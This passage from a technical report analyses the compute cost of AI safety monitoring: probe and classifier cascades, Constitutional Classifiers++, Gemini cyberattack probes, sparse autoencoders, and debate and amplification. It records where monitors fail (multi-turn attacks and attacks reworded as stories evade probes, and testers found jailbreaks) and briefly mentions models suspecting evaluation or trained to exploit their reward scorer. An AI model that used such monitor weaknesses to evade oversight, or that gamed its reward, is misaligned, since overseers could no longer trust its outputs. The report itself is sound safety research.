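Both terms in the denominator limit the saving. If the first check uses a third as much compute as the second, the cascade can never cut compute by more than a factor of three, however few cases it passes on. A probe makes c₁ almost zero, so the limit becomes 1/p. For example, a cascade that passes on 5% of cases cuts compute by a factor of about 20.

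The share passed on depends on how accurate the first check is. If a share q of all cases is harmful, and the first check has recall r₁ and false-positive rate f₁, then

$$p = q\,r_1 + (1 - q)\,f_1$$

Harmful cases are rare in ordinary traffic, so q is close to zero and p is almost equal to f₁. Nearly all of the second check's compute therefore goes to the first check's false alarms.

A developer could cut that compute by making the first check flag fewer cases, but the harmful cases it misses never reach the second check. If the first check flags a share r₁ of harmful cases and the second flags a share r₂ of those, the cascade's recall is r₁ × r₂, which can't be higher than r₁.

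Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that the first check has a recall of 43% and a false-positive rate of 1%, as McKenzie and colleagues measured. It passes on about 10,000 conversations, of which 43 are harmful, so even a perfect second check would miss 57. If a looser threshold raised recall to 90% and false positives to 20% (invented figures), the second check would process about 200,000 conversations, including 90 harmful ones. The maximum compute saving would fall from a factor of 100 to a factor of five, but the two checks together could catch more than twice as many harmful conversations. This is why developers set the threshold of a low-compute first check loosely enough to raise many false alarms.

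The cascade that McKenzie and colleagues tested sends the second monitor the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, where the probe is least certain, and averages the two scores. For the better monitors, this usually matched the accuracy of the monitor alone with a third to a half of the compute. Combining the probe with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, run on only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain, worked as well as running the Llama model alone on every case.

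That selection rule probably wouldn't work on ordinary traffic. Half the cases in these tests were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between high-stakes cases and the rest. In traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the median conversation is plainly harmless, and the second monitor would use its compute on similarly harmless conversations. A developer would need to choose cases by their absolute scores instead.

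### Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented commercial cascade is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), which also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR that year. Anthropic built the cascade in three steps. The first increased the compute needed for oversight, and the other two greatly reduced it.

In the original Constitutional Classifiers, the output classifier didn't have access to the user's question, so it could miss answers that look harmless alone but are harmful as replies to a particular question. Anthropic's first step was to replace the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches of tokens as Claude writes it. Caching means it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for each batch. The exchange classifier used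 50% more compute than the original pair, whose output classifier was a smaller model.

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for serious failures, which it defined as any single method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate per attempt.

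In the second step, Anthropic added the small first classifier that passes on about 10% of traffic, and built the larger one on Claude Haiku 4.5. This system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Staging accounts for less than half of that improvement, because the newer classifier and better software had already cut compute by a factor of three.

In the third step, a linear probe on all the layers of the guarded model replaced the small classifier. Like the first output classifier, the probe has to score unfinished answers, although each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe's score for those words towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Anthropic's training method instead gives most weight to the positions where the probe's score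 is highest:

$$\text{weight at token } t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Here z̄ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. A harmless opening gets a low score and therefore almost no weight, so the probe isn't penalized for scoring it as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a high weight and a large penalty, which is appropriate because a single flag stops the answer. Averaging keeps one stray token from triggering a flag. In use, the probe keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

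On about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information, the probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the one built on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Its mistakes also overlapped less with those of the large classifier than the two classifiers' mistakes did with each other. In the final system, the probe therefore still counts after it has passed a case on:

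$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table shows all four systems. Compute is relative to the older pair of classifiers, which Anthropic rebuilt for the comparison.

| System | Relative compute | Serious failures per 1,000 test attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
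| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The more than 40-fold compute saving in the abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. The 8-fold saving is relative to the cascade of two classifiers. Compared with the system Anthropic started from, the saving is about 29-fold.

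The threefold improvement in the large classifier accounts for part of the 40-fold saving. The probe and the staging together account for the rest, a factor of about 14. The cascade formula gives 18, because the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic (1/0.055 ≈ 18). One possible reason for the difference is that suspicious exchanges are longer than average. On the recorded attempts, a similar combination beat the large classifier alone with a hundredth of its compute, which would mean passing on about 1% of exchanges. Such a large saving wasn't possible on production traffic.

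Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute used to run Claude "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", compared with 23.7% for the first generation. In the production test, however, the system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet uses less compute per token than Opus, the same large classifier would add more than 1% to Sonnet's compute.

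The 0.05% flag rate, the share of requests the system would refuse, comes from a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real traffic without acting on the result. Anthropic compares this rate with the 0.38% it reported for the first generation, but its rebuilt version of that generation refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. The probe therefore mainly saved compute and did not clearly reduce refusals.

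There is only weak evidence that the final system is also harder to defeat. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the failure rate of the cascade without a probe, we would expect 1.7 failures in that many attempts, so finding only one could easily be chance. The results do suggest that an eightfold cut in compute didn't make the system much worse.

### Probes on long prompts

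Anthropic's recorded test cases contained at most 20,000 tokens each, but users can send far longer prompts to some models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The probes use activations from a layer halfway through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They compared the probes with Flash itself, prompted to classify the same requests.

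| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
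| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The simplest probe failed on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens, which dilutes the signal. If 100 suspicious tokens in a prompt of 900,000 score ten points higher than the rest, they raise the average by only about 0.001. Taking the highest score avoids dilution but produces false alarms, since a longer text has more tokens that could score high by accident. If one token in a million did so, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. The best of the probes trained only on short prompts takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest result, which lets a short suspicious passage trigger a flag and usually prevents a single odd token from doing so.

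This probe needed less than a ten-thousandth of Flash's compute. Its overall accuracy relative to Flash's depends on how much a false alarm matters. Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one figure, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. By that measure, the probe's error was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0%. When false alarms counted 50 times as much, the same type of probe had a lower error than Flash, 0.9% against 1.3%.

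A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. The cascade treats prompts with a probe score below a lower threshold as harmless and those above an upper threshold as attacks, and sends only the rest to Flash. Checking every prompt with Flash could roughly double the cost of a service that runs on Flash, so the cascade would cut the overhead from about 100% to about 2%.

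Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. Both are higher than a fiftieth (2%), which is possible if the prompts passed on were shorter than average. In a test set that mixes ordinary prompts with some of 900,000 tokens, the compute used depends much more on the number of tokens passed on than on the number of prompts. The same applies to p in the cascade formula when cases vary a lot in length.

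Google DeepMind used these findings when it added probes to the versions of Gemini that the public uses. The tests covered only what users sent, not Gemini's answers.

### Spending a fixed budget

A cascade fixes the order of the checks, and the developer chooses the thresholds. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*, treat the whole arrangement as a budget problem. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the Hua framework combines several monitors to get the highest recall for a budget that covers both running the monitors and acting on what they flag.

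The framework relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. For each case, one calculates how much more likely its monitor scores would be if the case were harmful than if it were harmless:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{scores} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{scores} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

The lemma shows that flagging the cases with the highest ratios gives the highest possible recall for any given false-positive rate. If two monitors make independent errors, their ratios multiply, so a case with moderately suspicious scores from both may deserve a flag more than one with a very suspicious score from only one. Anthropic's weighted sum of the probe's and the classifier's scores is similar, since adding the logarithms of ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

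The harder decision is how to divide the budget. Suppose, using invented figures, that a second monitor costs 1 unit per case, a human review costs 1,000, and the developer has 100,000 units to spend on a million cases that a probe has already scored. The developer could pay for reviews of the 100 cases with the highest probe scores, or run the second monitor on the top 50,000 cases and pay for 50 reviews. The second plan catches more only if the monitor more than doubles the share of reviewed cases that turn out to be harmful. When human review is the larger expense, an accurate monitor can be worth its compute because it avoids wasted reviews.

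### Labels and unfamiliar cases

A probe learns what to detect from its training examples, so a developer has to decide in advance what to look for. For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 training examples, including short attacks that cybersecurity specialists chose and labelled. Only 41 examples were attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. In testing, the ten-token probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, while Flash missed 14%. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had reworded as stories, while Flash missed 21%. A large language model has learned about many kinds of text before it is used as a monitor, but a probe has to learn to separate harmful activations from harmless ones using a few thousand examples.

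Probes can also learn to react to individual words. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit. The probe classified it as high-stakes, but changed its result when they removed the word "emergency". A human or a larger monitor would easily recognize this as a false alarm, which is another reason to use a probe as a first check rather than let it block users by itself.

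Models can supply some of the labels. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their data and checked samples by hand, and Anthropic used a classifier's scores to train its probe. Adding 32 examples from the setting where McKenzie and colleagues' probe would run improved its accuracy, and with more of them it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to do the same job. But examples of the most serious behaviour may be rare or nonexistent, and a developer who has to invent them can't be sure that the real cases will produce similar activations.

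### A new probe for each model

A separate classifier reads text, so a developer can use the same one with a new model. But a probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model. Weights for vectors of 8,192 numbers can't be applied to a model with a different width, and two models of the same width may represent the same idea with different numbers. Anthropic's experiments used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, while the production system for Sonnet 4.5 uses Sonnet 4.5's own activations.

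Retraining a probe takes little compute. McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe in at most two hours on a single GPU, using activations they had already saved. Their entire project cost about $7,000 in compute, including failed experiments and the much more expensive fine-tuning of comparison models. Even if each of the 3,175 Gemini training examples had 10,000 tokens, recomputing the activations would require processing about 32 million tokens, a tiny amount for a large AI service.

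Activations take up much more space than text, so saving them can become a problem when a probe uses every layer. Kramár and colleagues, who use a single layer, recommend storing activations on disk so that researchers can try many probe designs quickly. Anthropic found that moving activations from all layers in and out of storage took longer than computing them again, so it recomputes them during training.

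Testing is probably the larger expense. The developer has to choose new thresholds and check that the new probe still works on difficult cases. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on its final system. A company that releases several models a year could reuse much of the training data and many of the test cases, but it would have to repeat some of this work for each release.

### Who can run a probe

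Only someone with access to a model's activations can run a probe on it. Companies that use a closed model through its developer's interface, and many outside evaluators, normally receive only text. They could ask the developer to run a probe, but they would have to trust the developer's choice of training data and threshold. With an open-weight model such as Llama, whose parameters anyone can download, they can run both the model and the probe themselves.

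An outside party could also run the closed model's text through an open model and train a probe on the open model's activations. This loses most of the compute savings, because the probe no longer uses activations that have already been computed. An open model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token to produce them, as much as a text classifier of the same size.

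## What does it cost to run sparse autoencoders during deployment?

A probe checks a model's activations for one thing a developer chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into thousands or millions of features, which it learns without labelled examples, so in principle it could reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. It takes far more compute to run than a probe, and in most tests so far it has been no better at detecting known problems.

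### The encoder and the decoder

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, which describes a large set of autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 3 models,

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

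Here x is the activation vector, which has d numbers, and f holds one value for each of F features. The encoder matrix has one row of d weights per feature, the decoder matrix has one column per feature, and the b terms are constants. The function σ sets low values to zero, and in Gemma Scope 2 each feature has its own threshold for this. If three features have values of 4, 0.3 and −2 and each has a threshold of 1, σ returns 4, 0 and 0.

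Training reduces the squared difference between x and its reconstruction while penalizing the number of active features. The Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders are trained to average between 10 and 150 active features per token. This training doesn't force a feature to match a concept people would recognize, so researchers have to look at the texts that activate it and try to name what the texts have in common.

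The encoder uses nearly all the compute. It has to multiply the activation vector by every row of its weight matrix, because finding out which features are active requires calculating all their values. That takes about 2 × d × F operations per token. With a width (d) of 8,192, a million features (F) and 150 of them active, the encoder performs 16.4 billion operations. The decoder performs only 2.5 million, because it needs only the columns of the active features. Software that also multiplied the zero values of inactive features would need another 16.4 billion operations in the decoder. A monitor that uses only the feature values can leave out the decoder.

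### The overhead on a 70-billion-parameter model

A dense model with N parameters performs 2N operations per token, so if a developer runs autoencoders with F features on each of L layers,

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{2\,d\,F\,L}{2N} = \frac{d\,F\,L}{N}$$

The table applies this to a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. The model itself needs 140 billion operations per token, and its weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

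| Autoencoders | Encoder operations per token | Overhead | Memory for encoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million features, one layer | 16 billion | 12% | 16 GB |
| 16 million features, one layer | 262 billion | 190% | 262 GB |
| 65,536 features on each of 80 layers | 86 billion | 61% | 86 GB |

Keeping the decoders in memory as well would double the figures in the last column. The largest autoencoder would then need 524 gigabytes, nearly four times as much as the model.

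The overhead in chip time should be close to the overhead in operations, because the encoder's weights increase both terms in Erdil's formula by the same percentage. The overhead would be higher for mixture-of-experts models. If a model of the same width used only 20 billion parameters per token, the autoencoder with a million features would add 41%.

An encoder with a million features has 8.2 billion weights, so it uses about as much compute as an 8-billion-parameter text monitor that reads everything once. McKenzie and colleagues matched a monitor of that size with a probe that used about a millionth of the compute. To be worth running on all traffic, an autoencoder has to provide something that neither the probe nor the text monitor does.

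The sizes in the table are realistic. McDougall and colleagues released autoencoders with about 16,000 and 256,000 features for every layer of each Gemma 3 model. The largest model has 27 billion parameters, 62 layers and a width of 5,376. Running the smaller autoencoder on the output of every layer would add about 20% to this model's compute, and the larger one would add about 320%. Researchers studying a few thousand prompts can easily run either, but a company serving millions of users would notice even a 20% increase.

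### Running less of the autoencoder

Running a sparse autoencoder on one layer instead of 80 divides the added compute by 80. In the third row of the table, the overhead would fall from 61% to 0.8%. The developer then has to find a layer that contains the relevant information, and will miss features that appear only in other layers.

A developer who already knows which features matter can calculate only those. Calculating a hundred features takes 1.6 million operations per token in this model, about 0.001% of its compute. Calculating only some features works for autoencoders with a separate threshold for each feature, as in Gemma Scope 2. Another common design, TopK, keeps only the features with the highest values, so the developer has to calculate every feature to determine which ones to keep.

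A single autoencoder feature, computed from one row of weights and a threshold, is a linear probe. Its only difference from an ordinary probe is that its weights came from the autoencoder's training instead of labelled examples. A developer who runs only chosen features uses little compute, as with probes, but loses the chance to notice unexpected features, which is the main reason to run the whole autoencoder.

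The third way to reduce the overhead is to run the full autoencoder only on suspicious traffic. If a probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, as in Anthropic's production cascade, the 12% overhead falls to 0.6% and the 190% overhead to about 10%. However, activations take up too much space to keep for every token, so the model has to process the flagged text again unless the system starts the autoencoder as soon as the probe flags something. Reprocessing adds at most another 5.5%, which is much more than the 0.6% for the smaller autoencoder, but the total would still be modest.

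### Training the autoencoder and naming its features

For a busy service, running an autoencoder on all traffic soon takes more compute than training it did. Suppose a developer trains the autoencoder with a million features on 10 billion tokens. For each token, the 70-billion-parameter model uses 140 billion operations to produce the activations. If the learning step takes twice as much compute as running both halves of the autoencoder, training adds about 98 billion operations per token. Over all 10 billion tokens, the total equals the compute needed to run the encoder on about 145 billion tokens, which is fewer than DeepSeek's service generated in one day.

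Training a whole suite of sparse autoencoders is a much bigger project. The best published figure is for the first Gemma Scope suite, and it is now dated. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute on the suite as it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Since training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, the same compute could have run Gemma 2 9B on about 45% as many tokens as it was trained on.

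Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers five models with up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues call such suites "costly" compared with probes. To save compute, they started training the autoencoders for the chat models from those they had already trained on the base models. Some of their autoencoders span several layers at once. The compute for these would normally grow with the square of the number of layers, but with software that skips inactive features, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

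Each new model needs its own autoencoders, just as it needs its own probes. When the new model is a modified version of the old one, fine-tuning the old autoencoders may be enough. A Google DeepMind team compared fine-tuning with training from scratch and generally found no significant difference on its detection task.

Naming the features is fairly cheap. Gemma Scope 2 has a language model read passages that activate a feature and passages that don't, then write a description. It tests the description by asking the model to predict which of several other passages will activate the feature. At GPT-5.4-mini's May 2026 prices, describing a million features would cost about $4,200, assuming each description takes 5,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens. Testing the descriptions might double that.

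The descriptions can be wrong, which matters more than their price. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly but was automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

### Tests against plain probes

If autoencoders isolate the concepts that a model uses, a detector built on a few of their features should learn from fewer examples and be less easily misled by irrelevant details. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this, mostly with the model Gemma 2 9B, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and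 trained a simple classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods that use the model's raw activations.

Their main measure imitates the choice a practitioner faces. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its result on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with the autoencoder-based classifiers added. With plenty of training data, they picked an autoencoder-based classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

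The autoencoders brought no meaningful average improvement in any of the tests with poor data, where the researchers had expected them to help most. In these tests, the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and mislabeled up to half the examples. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, the autoencoders often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

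An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for autoencoders on one biology dataset. It used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the value at the last token. When they switched to the highest value on 60 of their datasets, the share on which autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% after they added the attention probe, which lets raw-activation probes use the whole text too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern in which promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough method to compare them with.

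In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar negative result on a task closer to AI oversight, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that looked harmful. A linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on data like its training data and 0.999 on the other datasets. Classifiers that used five or more autoencoder features were nearly perfect on data like their training data, but they generalized less well than the probe to the other datasets, although the team had predicted they would generalize better.

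Part of the gap came from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its score on unfamiliar data fell by 0.039 to 0.048, depending on the autoencoder, but its score on familiar data barely changed. The autoencoder had therefore discarded some information that the probe needed. Partly because of these results, the team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

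Later work suggests that a good reconstruction is poor evidence of good features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. In the version for the ICML conference, three of the four designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may have a different structure, but an autoencoder that misses most features can't provide the broad coverage that would justify its compute.

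### Objections to the tests

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the DeepMind team's conclusions. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that work better on unfamiliar data. The experiments tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that could be false even if the autoencoder isolated the concepts perfectly. Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing that they have become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on such data.

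Marks would rather test uses that depend on people understanding an autoencoder's features. For example, a classifier might rely on a person's gender when it should judge only their profession, with no available examples that separate the two. A probe for gender would need such examples. With an autoencoder, a person could read the feature descriptions and remove the features related to gender. Marks and others did this in earlier work, although he acknowledges that the simpler method of deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task.

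The DeepMind researchers replied that more than one experiment had led them to change direction. Several other applications had also failed, and the successes looked narrow. They also argued that overseers need to detect things like harmful intent, so a large gap between autoencoders and probes on that task counts against autoencoders, whatever the reason. This seems right for a developer deciding what to run on live traffic. Marks's objection matters more for deciding whether autoencoders are worth studying.

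Both groups found autoencoders useful for examining data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only their harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have learned to rely on punctuation. They fixed the dataset before training any detectors, so the linear probe benefited too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that exposed wrong labels in a standard grammar dataset, although logistic regression also exposed them.

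This kind of work happens before deployment, on a limited amount of text, so the overheads in the table hardly matter. When Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, nine months after the negative results, it invited researchers to use the autoencoders in similar ways, to debug models, audit agents, and speed up work on safety measures.

### Personal data at Rakuten

The clearest favourable case is Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that uses autoencoder features to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) calls this the first known use of sparse autoencoders in a company's guardrails. Goodfire develops interpretability tools and built the system with Rakuten, so it had an interest in the result.

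The detector runs a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each message instead of using the activations of the model that answers the user. An encoder with 32,768 features processes the activations from Llama's twelfth layer, and a classifier marks each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. For privacy reasons, the developers trained the classifier only on artificial messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

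On real messages, the autoencoder-based classifier found a larger share of the personal data than any probe on the raw activations, including attention probes. Goodfire suggests several reasons why this result differs from the earlier tests. The change from artificial to real messages may have been larger than the changes in those tests. The autoencoder had eight times as many features as the model's width, compared with mostly 32 times in earlier work. The task was also to label single tokens instead of whole prompts. Finally, much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support, and the autoencoder lost its advantage on English text alone.

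The advantage may not always hold, even for this task. According to the notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two Goodfire staff members, autoencoder features sometimes detect personal data less well than raw activations do.

Goodfire reports that the system costs from 10 times less than GPT-5 Mini to 500 times less than Claude Opus 4.1 for the same job at similar accuracy. The saving comes from using a small model that generates no text, so a plain probe on the same model would save as much. The encoder needs about 270 million operations per token, while the first 12 of Llama's 32 layers need about 6 billion. The autoencoder therefore adds about 4% to the monitor's compute, which is easy to justify if it improves detection at all.

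A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, did as well as the autoencoder system at finding the exact boundaries of personal data, and better when partial matches counted. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some situations. But it argues that a company already running Llama on every message can add autoencoder-based detectors with almost no extra compute, while each new task for DeBERTa requires more training or another model to run. A company with one thing to detect would probably use less compute with DeBERTa. Sharing one set of activations makes more sense when there are dozens of rules to enforce, although plain probes can share them too.

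### Explaining activations in words

Feature lists are hard to read, even with good labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method that describes an activation vector in ordinary sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The other, cut off at the layer the vector came from, predicts the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

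Each description is about 500 tokens long, and the copy that writes it is as large as the original model. Describing the activations at every token would mean writing about 500 tokens for each token the model processes. If writing a token takes three times as much compute as reading one, this would take about 1,400 times the compute of the average Claude.ai exchange. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for whole transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens and infeasible for every token of a production training run. They think autoencoders or probes might be able to handle that volume.

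Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two chip-hours to train a probe, once they had saved the activations.

In practice, the researchers describe only a sample of tokens. To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, they chose 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript. Describing those 50 means writing about 25,000 tokens, which takes roughly 3.5 times the compute of an average Claude.ai exchange. If a monitor that uses less compute selected 1% of exchanges to analyze this way, the overhead would be about 3.5%.

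A random sample of 50 tokens has a 61% chance of missing a relevant passage that makes up 1% of a response. In one test, the sampled descriptions mentioned suspicion of an evaluation less often than Claude openly wrote about it, apparently because those remarks took up only a small part of long responses. The descriptions also contain invented details. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, but checking for recurrence requires several descriptions instead of one.

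The extra compute helps in some investigations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. With the written descriptions, the agent could identify the cause without seeing any training data. A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd habits, but none for the idea that connected the habits. An investigation like this covers a few conversations with one model, so even writing 500 tokens per activation can be practical.

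## How many model calls do debate and amplification need?

Some answers are too hard for a person or a small monitor to check by reading them. Debate and amplification use extra model calls (separate runs, each with its own prompt) to break the checking into easier pieces. They can take ten or a hundred times as much compute as answering the question. But their inventors proposed them as training methods, so a developer can make most of the calls once, during training.

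### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game between two copies of a model. Both copies answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each copy for winning, and one copy's gain is the other's loss. To save human time, a developer can train another model to predict the judge's decisions and use it for most debates.

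"AI safety via debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to think of passports, because Alice had a reason to look for flaws in Bob's answer.

A complete comparison of the two destinations would cover every argument and every reply. If each of six turns had five plausible statements, there would be 5⁶ = 15,625 possible debates, and the judge reads only one. That debate is good evidence only if both debaters choose their best arguments and if, as Irving and colleagues claim, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

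### Counting the calls in a debate

If two debaters each make three speeches of 300 tokens and a judge writes a 200-token verdict, the debate takes seven calls and 2,000 written tokens, compared with one call and 300 tokens for a direct answer. Some experimenters strengthen the debaters by generating several drafts of each speech and keeping the most persuasive one. With 16 drafts per speech, the debate uses nearly 100 times as many written tokens as a direct answer.

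| | Calls | Tokens written | Relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 300 | 1 |
| Debate | 7 | 2,000 | 6.7 |
| Debate, best of 16 drafts | 97 | 29,000 | 97 |

The debaters and the judge also have to read. Without a cache, the speaker reads 300 tokens on the second turn, 600 on the third, and so on up to 1,500 on the sixth. The judge reads another 1,800, for a total of 6,300. If writing a token costs three times as much as reading one, and all the models are the same size, the debate costs about 14 times as much as the direct answer. With caching, each debater reads only the opponent's latest speech, and the ratio falls to about 10. Choosing among 16 drafts requires a model to read those too, which raises the cached total to about 130 times the cost of a direct answer.

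These ratios leave out the question, which may be much longer than the speeches. If it comes with a 10,000-token document, the direct answer also takes much more compute. The debate then takes less than three times as much compute as the direct answer if the debaters share one cached copy of the document and the judge reads it once. Without caching, each of the seven calls processes the full document, and the ratio is about 7.5.

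### Counting the calls in amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers a person who can't answer a question alone but can split it into easier ones. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the person might ask which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the model answer these subquestions, and the person combines the answers. A second model can learn to split questions and combine answers, so the person doesn't have to take part every time.

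If the subquestions are still too hard, the copies can split them further. When every question has b subquestions and the splitting continues for d levels, the number of questions is

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1} - 1}{b - 1}$$

If each question takes one call, this gives 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 calls for b = 5 and d = 3. Four levels require 781 calls, and six require 19,531.

The formula undercounts if a model writes each subquestion in a separate call, as in Christiano and colleagues' system. Each of the 31 questions above the lowest level then needs five calls to write subquestions and one to combine the answers. With the 125 answers at the lowest level, the total is 311 calls, about twice the formula's count. But these calls often concern the same long document, and processing it only once saves a lot of compute. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, reusing that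 work across questions made training about ten times faster.

Debate can need far fewer calls for the same question. Finding the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing pairs takes 999 comparisons, arranged in a tree about ten levels deep. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate needs only two statements. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. But the debaters must already be good at finding the best destination, so training has to supply the ability that the tree of comparisons would otherwise provide.

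### How much compute an honest debater needs

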